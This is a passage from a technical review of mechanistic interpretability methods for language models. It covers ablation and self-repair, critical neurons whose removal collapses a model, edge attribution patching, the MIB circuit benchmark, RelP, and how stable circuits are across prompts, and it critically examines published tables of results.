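Optimal ablation also has weaknesses. It uses the same constant for every prompt but fits that constant to the prompt set, so if every prompt had the same right answer, the search would find a constant that promotes that answer. Each component also needs its own search, whereas mean ablation gets the means of all components from one pass over the reference prompts. And because the search picks the constant that gives the best task performance, a low score shows that the network can do the task without the component, but the component may still contribute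 when it isn't ablated.

### Self-repair

Even with a harmless replacement, ablation can understate a component's importance if later components compensate for its loss, as they do for the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues called this compensation the Hydra effect in a 2023 paper. Pochinkov and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that redundancy appears even in transformers trained without dropout, a method that switches off random units during training and so gives a network an obvious reason to develop backups.

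Researchers can detect self-repair by measuring the effect of an ablation in more than one way. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, describe three measurements:

- For the total effect, they replace the head's output and let everything after it respond.
- For the direct effect, they run the model unchanged and replace only the head's term in the final sum.
- For the indirect effect, they replace the head's output, let the later components respond, and put the original term back at the end.

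In the earlier example, a component has a direct effect of 2.0 but a total effect of 0.2 because later components compensate for 90% of the direct effect. Ordinary ablation measures the total effect, so screening with it would lead researchers to dismiss this component as a false positive.

Some of the repair may happen without a backup component. The normalisation step divides the final stream by its size, so removing one term makes the others contribute more. Suppose the logit difference is 3, of which the head contributes 1 and everything else 2. If removing the head makes the stream 10% smaller, the other terms contribute $2/0.9 = 2.22$, and the logit difference falls by 0.78 instead of 1.

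Gould and colleagues studied a head in Pythia-1.4B that promotes the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". They ablated it on ordinary text and, where this raised the loss, calculated how much of the increase came from predicting the next item in a sequence.

| Effect | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 38.2% | 33% |
| Indirect | 6.5% | 5.8% |
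| Total | 27% | 30% |

Changing the replacement value shifts these shares by at most five points, while switching from the direct to the indirect effect shifts them by about 30. Gould and colleagues didn't try zero ablation, so the table shows only that mean and resample ablation agree for this head. It also doesn't show how much the later layers repaired, because each figure is a share of its own total and the totals could differ greatly in size. Succession's share is lower for the total effect than for the direct effect, which could mean that later components compensate on sequences or that the ablation does more indirect damage to other text.

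On each of 64 prompts with numbered lists, this head had a larger direct effect on the right answer than any other head. Gould and colleagues take this as evidence that the head is necessary for continuing such lists. But the direct effect excludes any response by later components, so the result shows only that the head contributes most in the intact model. Testing whether the model would fail without the head requires measuring the total effect.

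### Neurons that every task needs

Some components are so important to the model overall that removing them ruins every task. The "universal" heads in the compressed-sensing study were one example. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of neurons with this property. They added random noise to the embeddings of one 30-token text 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. They then zeroed neurons from the top of the list until the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had risen at least tenfold. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

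In 21 models, ablating between 3 and 45 neurons was enough to break the model. Three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters scored zero afterwards on all seven benchmarks, which included mathematics, programming and factual questions. Most of the ablated neurons were in the outer layers, in the output projection of the MLP block, so they are not all neurons in the sense used so far.

Llama 3.3 70B fell from 44.2% to zero in mathematics, so a researcher who tested only mathematics could easily have mistaken the ablated neurons for mathematics neurons. Comparing them with randomly chosen neurons wouldn't reveal the mistake, since a random set would almost never include the critical few. One warning sign is a score far below guessing. In the physics results of Onami and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 28.8% to zero on GPQA Diamond, a science test with four options per question, where guessing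 would give about 25%. Measuring perplexity on ordinary text is a more direct check for general damage to the model.

Deletion alone can't explain these collapses. Zeroing three neurons in Gemma-7B raised its perplexity from 10 to about $6 \times 10^{21}$. A model that gave every token in Gemma's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of about 256,000. The ablated model must therefore assign far higher probability to wrong tokens than to the correct ones, which fits Li and Janson's description of spoofing.

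Ablating these critical neurons one at a time reveals little about the damage from ablating them together. Qin and colleagues measured perplexity after ablating every possible subset of the four critical neurons in each of two small models.

| Critical neurons zeroed | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
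| three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| all four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Ablating a list of top-scoring neurons that happened to include three of the four would do moderate damage, but extending the list slightly to include the fourth would destroy every ability at once. This could explain why Onami and colleagues saw specific damage turn into general collapse when they doubled the length of their lists, but they didn't test this explanation.

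Ranking by gradient didn't find the critical neurons. In three of the largest models, zeroing the 1,000 neurons with the largest gradients raised perplexity only modestly. Qin and colleagues attribute this to gradients being tied to particular inputs. Redundancy is another possible reason, because a neuron can have a small gradient when other neurons perform the same function. Qin and colleagues tested gradient size and activation size only separately. The product of the two, which estimates the effect of zero ablation, might have worked better.

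Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, found similar sets with another method. They selected the neurons among the most active on all four test prompts (general knowledge, mathematics, programming and several languages), then zeroed a growing share of them until the model failed. Zeroing 30 of these "keystone neurons" was enough to make Llama 3.1 8B fail, and zeroing 90 was enough for the version trained to follow instructions. The two studies count neurons very differently (about 1.2 million for this model in one, 226 million for a model of the same design in the other), so their tiny percentages are not comparable.

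Ji and colleagues describe the result as a collapse of all the model's abilities. Perplexity on web text supports this much more strongly for one of the two models below than for the other.

| Model and neurons zeroed | Accuracy in mathematics | Perplexity on web text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, none | 49.6% | 11.8 |
| keystone | 0% | 522 |
| random | 48.6% | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 94.2% | 15.7 |
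| keystone | 0% | 19.5 |
| random | 63.8% | 17.2 |

With its keystone neurons removed, Qwen3-8B scored zero on all four benchmarks but still predicted web text nearly as well as it did with random neurons removed. It must have kept much of its knowledge of language. Perhaps it could no longer complete a long answer or put one in the expected form. Accuracy can't distinguish this failure from producing nonsense, because both score zero. Removing random neurons also did damage, lowering Qwen3-8B's mathematics score by 30 points.

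Ji and colleagues also tried replacement values other than zero. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they fixed each keystone neuron either at its average value or at its value on the first token of the answer. The model scored zero on all four benchmarks either way, so the collapse isn't just a result of setting the neurons to zero. Keystone neurons vary little compared with their average, but that variation can be large in absolute terms. A neuron that averages 100 and typically varies by 5 varies ten times as much as one whose whole activation is 0.5, and later layers may depend on that variation. Ji and colleagues conclude that the model needs the right value at each token.

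### Removing and restoring the same heads

Patching can help distinguish a component that carries information about a task from one that merely keeps the model working. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, applied both ablation and patching to the same sets of heads. Their prompts contain 200 symbols, either 150 Bs and 50 Cs or the reverse, and ask the model to answer "various" or "successful", neither of which is correct. They measured the count effect $\Delta$, the change in the logit difference between the two words when the counts are reversed.

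The removal score compares the count effect before and after zeroing the heads:

$$\text{removal} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{ablated}}|}{|\Delta|} .$$

For the recovery score, they replace the heads' outputs on one kind of prompt with their average outputs on the other kind. If this moves the logit difference by $\Gamma$ in the expected direction, then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|} .$$

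Both scores are 1 if the heads account for the whole count effect. They are also equal whenever the heads' contributions are additive. In the earlier example from Khemais's proof, two heads each add +3 on one prompt and −1 on the other, so the totals are +6 and −2 and the difference is 8. Deleting one head leaves +3 and −1, a difference of 4, and patching it moves the total by 4, so both scores are 0.5. Deletion and patching gave different results in that example only because each prompt was considered separately.

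When the two scores differ, the heads must interact with each other or with the rest of the network. The next table gives one component's scores in three small networks. The signals $a$, $b$ and $s$ are 1 on "high" prompts and 0 on "low" prompts, while $g$ is 1 on both.

| Network and component | Removal | Recovery, high value into low prompt | Recovery, low value into high prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
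| $\min(1, a+b)$, component $a$ (redundant) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $ab$, component $a$ (both needed) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $gs$, component $g$ (constant) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Ablation gives both the second and third components a score of 1, although only the second carries any information about the prompt. A keystone neuron with nearly the same value on both prompts would look like the third. Li, Khargonekar and Shen average the two directions of recovery for their main score. That average would be 0.5 for both the first and second components, so it helps to report each direction separately. They also do this, and the two directions never differed by more than 0.05 for their selected heads.

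They selected heads in Pythia-410M with two methods. The first ranks heads by how much their direct contribution to the logit difference changes with the counts. The second builds a set one head at a time, adding the head that most improves the average of removal and recovery. The table compares sets of equal size.

| Order of the symbols | Heads | Ranking: removal | Ranking: recovery | Joint search: removal | Joint search: recovery |
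| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bs first | 1 | 0.920 | 0.960 | 0.906 | 0.974 |
| Cs first | 12 | 0.704 | 0.648 | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.934 | 0.831 | 0.916 | 0.914 |
| Random | about 7 | 0.895 | 0.716 | 0.866 | 0.823 |

Random heads from the same layers had removal scores of 0.02 to 0.07, so both methods found heads that matter. But the heads from the ranking score higher on removal in every row, and those from the joint search score higher on recovery. With the Cs first, the ranking's heads remove more of the count effect than they restore, while the joint search's heads restore more than they remove. A researcher who used only one of the two tests would choose different heads depending on which test it was.

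The scores also depend on the replacement value and on where in the prompt the intervention is made. In separate experiments with eight kinds of replacement, the lowest removal score for each order of symbols ranged from 0.52 to 0.81, and the lowest recovery score from 0.57 to 0.84. All the interventions above act at the last position of the prompt. When Li and colleagues intervened on the same heads at the positions of the symbols instead, the removal score was at most 0.059 and the recovery score was about zero.

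They then tested whether heads selected on symbols matter for ordinary language. The model read 16 short reports, such as "the item is not closed", and answered a yes-or-no question about whether more of them supported one state than the other. It was right 77.2% of the time. Ablating eight heads selected only on symbolic prompts with yes-or-no answers lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers and 15.2 for heads selected on the reports themselves. The symbolic heads had similar removal and recovery scores, 0.43 and 0.46, but even this agreement doesn't show what the heads do. They could compare the evidence for the two states, or they could just help produce "yes" or "no" after other components have compared it. Ablating them on yes-or-no questions that involve no counting would help distinguish these possibilities.

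## Benchmarks and repeated runs

A circuit is a set of components together with the connections between them. Benchmarks of gradient methods mostly test circuits by ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring how well the model still does the task. A method's ranking therefore reflects how well it builds circuits, which can differ from how well it scores single heads or neurons.

### Connections and faithfulness

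The residual stream is a sum, so a component's input contains a separate term from each earlier component. This lets researchers patch a single connection, or edge. To patch the edge from component $u$ to component $v$, they replace $u$'s clean value with its corrupted value in $v$'s input only, while other components still receive the clean value. If $u$ is an early head and $v$ is a Name Mover Head, this measures how much the Name Mover Head directly depends on the early head.

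The usual measure of a circuit $C$ is its faithfulness, the share of the task metric that survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

$m(C)$ is the metric with only the circuit intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the metric with everything ablated. Suppose the logit difference between Mary and John is 3 in the full model and −3 when every component has its value from the corrupted prompt. A circuit with a logit difference of 0 then has a faithfulness of 0.5, although it gives both names the same logit. A circuit with a logit difference of 4.5 has a faithfulness of 1.25. Values above 1 are possible because a circuit can leave out heads that lower the logit difference.

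### Edge attribution patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied attribution patching to edges. The score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$(u_{\text{corrupted}} - u_{\text{clean}})\cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v},$$

where $x_v$ is the input of $v$ on the clean prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass supply every difference and every gradient, so each further edge takes only a dot product. The circuit consists of the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores.

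By the chain rule, a component's attribution patching score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges. Suppose a head raises the metric by 2 through one later head and lowers it by 2 through another. Its two edges score +2 and −2, so the head scores zero as a component.

The method fails with one popular metric, the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the intact model's. On the clean prompt this distance is zero, its minimum, so every gradient is also zero. Syed and colleagues used metrics such as the logit difference instead.

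Syed and colleagues tested the gradient method on three tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had worked out by hand: IOI, Greater-Than and completing the documentation of Python functions. It recovered the published edges better than ACDC, which patches edges directly, on two of the three. On the documentation task, running ACDC on the edges that the gradient method had kept worked better than the gradient method alone. Gupta and colleagues later found that ACDC did better than the gradient method in networks with planted circuits. Planted circuits are a better test because a circuit worked out by hand may include the wrong edges, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge.

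In 2024 Michael Hanna and colleagues applied integrated gradients to edges in a method called EAP-IG. Their version, IG-inputs, moves the embeddings from one prompt's values to the other's. A later variant, IG-activations, moves the activations layer by layer, so the number of passes also grows with the number of layers.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* compares such methods on the same tasks, with fixed prompt pairs and a hidden test set. Its circuit track has four tasks: IOI, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and ARC, which has school science questions in an easy and a challenge version. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. GPT-2 small is used only for IOI, since it gets 6% of the colour questions right. The benchmark also includes a small network with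 a planted IOI circuit.

Each method supplies circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. One summary figure, CPR, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, so it rewards circuits that do better than the full model. The other, CMD, measures the distance from the full model:

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk ,$$

where $C_k$ contains a share $k$ of the edges. Lower is better for CMD. The table shows some of the results, with averages calculated over all 11 combinations of task and model. The planted circuit has its own measure, AUROC, for which higher is better.

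| Method | Planted circuit (AUROC) | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | Colours, Qwen | ARC challenge, Llama | Average CMD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| The same, estimating mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
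| EAP-IG, moving the embeddings | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, moving the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | – |

*MIB* reports that EAP-IG with moving embeddings does best on average. On CMD, however, its lead over plain edge attribution patching comes entirely from IOI on Qwen. Without that result, plain edge attribution patching is slightly ahead (0.068 against 0.073). The results table has no error bars, so differences this small may be noise.

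The gap between the third and fourth rows is large because the benchmark ablates edges by patching in values from the paired prompt, which gives an advantage to scores that estimate this same intervention.

Whole components do badly largely because the benchmark measures size by counting all of a component's outgoing edges, so a circuit of whole heads fills much of its size limit with edges that the task doesn't need. Early heads add the most edges because they connect to the most later components. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether a gradient score ranks heads in the right order.

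CMD also depends little on the faithfulness of small circuits. *MIB* calculates the area with the trapezoidal rule, joining the ten points with straight lines, and 80% of the width lies between circuits with 20% of the edges and the full model. If all the circuits with 1% of the edges or fewer had a faithfulness of zero, they would add only 0.014 to the score. Yet a person could only study a circuit of about that size or smaller, since 1% of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,500 edges is already 325.

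### RelP

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with a signal from layer-wise relevance propagation, a 2015 technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. That technique's rules pass the output back layer by layer and are designed to keep the total constant, which is why *RelP* uses the frozen attention weights and halved gradients described earlier.

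*RelP: Faithful and Efficient Circuit Discovery via Relevance Patching* compared RelP and attribution patching with exact patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs in eight models. RelP improved on attribution patching most for MLP blocks and the residual stream. For the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains were smaller for attention outputs, which attribution patching already estimates fairly well.

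The figure of 0.006 is a Pearson correlation, which one extreme error can bring close to zero even if all the other scores are accurate. Most of the ordinary scores may therefore still have been useful. Attribution patching is known to do badly on the first MLP block of GPT-2 small, and a similar outlier could explain much of the result in GPT-2 Large.

Arora and colleagues ran RelP on *MIB*'s tasks with Llama 3.1. RelP's average CMD was 0.08, the same as plain edge attribution patching, while EAP-IG with moving embeddings averaged 0.10. RelP had the best score on three tasks, but two of those were ties, and the paper reports only the best of the RelP variants tried. These scores don't show a clear winner, although Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the benchmark's best attribution method. RelP's advantage is clearer for neurons.

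### How few neurons are enough

For subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues selected neurons on 300 prompt pairs and tested them on 40 others. About 200 neurons chosen by RelP were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. Ablating only those 200 removed nearly all the model's preference for the right verb form. The model has 458,752 neurons. A neuron selected at two token positions counts as two of the 200.

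This result depends on how the ablation is done. It covers only MLP neurons, so all the attention heads keep working. It also sets the neurons outside the 200 to their average values over sentences of the same kind, which preserves whatever those sentences have in common. The 200 neurons therefore carry the difference between singular and plural, but they couldn't produce the sentence alone.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the same behaviour in Pythia-70M, a model about a hundred times smaller. They probably needed so many because studies use the word "neuron" for two different things. Arora and colleagues note that earlier circuit studies used the entries of an MLP block's output vector, each of which mixes contributions from every neuron in the block. In Llama, they found that circuits of true neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits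 of these entries.

When Arora and colleagues selected connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 of up to 500,000 to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. By comparison, 200 neurons have at most 19,900 connections among themselves. Selecting neurons was therefore more efficient than selecting connections on this task, whereas *MIB* found the opposite for heads and MLP blocks.

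They also traced how the chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" RelP picked out 257 neurons for this question, and the researchers sorted 23 of them by hand into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. For five of the six groups, changing the group's activations changed the model's top answer. The sorting does not show how the other 234 neurons contribute. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

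### Good circuits from inaccurate scores

Syed and colleagues got good circuits from scores that were often wrong about individual edges. On the documentation task, attribution patching explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). They also fitted a line with a slope of 0.531 and concluded that the method overestimates effects by a factor of two. But a weak correlation flattens a fitted line even without systematic error. The slope equals the correlation ($\sqrt{0.27} = 0.52$) times the ratio of the two standard deviations, so the estimates and the exact effects must have had almost the same standard deviation.

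A circuit depends only on which edges make the cut, so errors that don't change the order are harmless. An inaccurate score can even give a better circuit than exact patching. Take the redundant pair from before, plus five small components that each contribute 0.1:

$$m = \min(1,\ a+b) + 0.1\,(c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4 + c_5),$$

where every component is 1 in the full model and 0 when ablated. The exact single effects of $a$ and $b$ are zero, which puts both below the five small components. Joint integrated gradients give them 0.5 each, which puts them at the top. The table shows the faithfulness of the circuits that result.

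| Components kept | Ranked by exact single effects | Ranked by joint integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 |

*MIB* gives two reasons why exact patching of edges did so badly on Qwen. One is interactions of this kind, and the other is that the researchers ran it on fewer prompts because it takes so long. Neither fully explains exact patching's AUROC of 0.28 on the planted circuit. Random noise would move the score towards 0.5, so some systematic effect must have ranked the true edges below the others.

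The choice of method should depend on its intended use. For a researcher who plans to patch heads one at a time, a method's agreement with exact patching matters more than its rank on a circuit leaderboard. The leaderboard is the better guide for keeping a set of components and ablating the rest, provided that it uses a similar ablation and circuit size.

### Circuits for single prompts

A benchmark score measures how well a circuit reproduces a model's choice between two answers under one kind of ablation. It doesn't show whether another sample of prompts would give the same circuit, or whether the circuit is more important for this task than for others. Stability may still affect the score. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on *MIB*, highlights two strategies that worked well for circuits: combining several methods and filtering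 out components whose contributions were unstable.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures consistency and specificity on six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers took the 10% of components with the highest scores as that prompt's circuit. The task circuit contains every component that appears in at least half of these circuits. Reuse is the share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit. The researchers ran the analysis once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the components and once with single neurons.

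They then ablated each task circuit on 200 new prompts. Necessity is the accuracy lost by ablating the circuit minus the accuracy lost by ablating a random set of the same size, divided by the original accuracy. The specificity gap is how many more percentage points accuracy on a task falls when they ablate its own circuit than when they ablate another task's.

| Circuit | Median reuse | Necessity, zero ablation | Necessity, mean ablation | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
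| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are thus consistent across prompts but not specific to a task, while circuits of neurons are specific to a task but vary across prompts. This pattern is nearly the same with zero and mean ablation. The researchers suggest that heads and blocks are too coarse to isolate one task, and that neurons are too fine to describe a whole task.

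The evidence about attention heads is much weaker than it looks in the table, because EAP-IG mostly selected MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so a circuit with 10% of the components has 24 members. On average, 20 to 24 of these were MLP blocks, depending on the task. Two circuits that each contain nearly every MLP block will mostly overlap, whatever the tasks, and zeroing nearly every MLP block will ruin any task. A test restricted to heads could give different results.

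The same imbalance affects the random control, which is supposed to contain as many MLP blocks as the circuit, all drawn from outside it. In Gemma 2 2B, only a few blocks remain outside the circuit. For addition in Llama-3.2-3B, the prompts' circuits contain all 28 blocks on average, which leaves none for the control. The measured necessity of these circuits may therefore be partly due to the control having too few MLP blocks.

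The low reuse of neurons may partly reflect how many were selected. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% is about 24,000 neurons per prompt, over a hundred times as many as Arora and colleagues needed for subject–verb agreement in a larger model. Most of these neurons probably have tiny scores whose order varies from prompt to prompt. Reuse remained low with the top 1%, but that is still about 2,400 neurons. An average over 1,000 prompts could also be stable even if reuse between single prompts is low. For example, Huang's ranking of GPT-2 small's heads barely changed between two sets of 100 prompts. Repeating the whole procedure on a new set of 1,000 prompts would show how stable the neuron circuits are.

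Components that recur across prompts sometimes don't determine the answer. On IOI, ablating the neurons in the task circuit left accuracy unchanged. The researchers saw the same in Gemma 2 2B with features, which are directions in the residual stream that a separately trained network extracts. Ablating the 256 features common to at least half the IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top 10% of features greatly lowered the probability of the right name. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name differ between prompts. Keeping only components with high scores on most prompts would therefore discard the ones that determine whether the model answers Mary or John.

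The circuit also depends heavily on the scoring method. For the same task and model, the circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23 for heads and MLP blocks, and 0.16 for neurons. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56 for heads and MLP blocks, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Some of the disagreement between methods may come from the direction of the patch, because the researchers computed RelP's gradient on the corrupted prompt and averaged EAP-IG's over points between the two prompts. Running both methods in the same direction would show how much disagreement remains.
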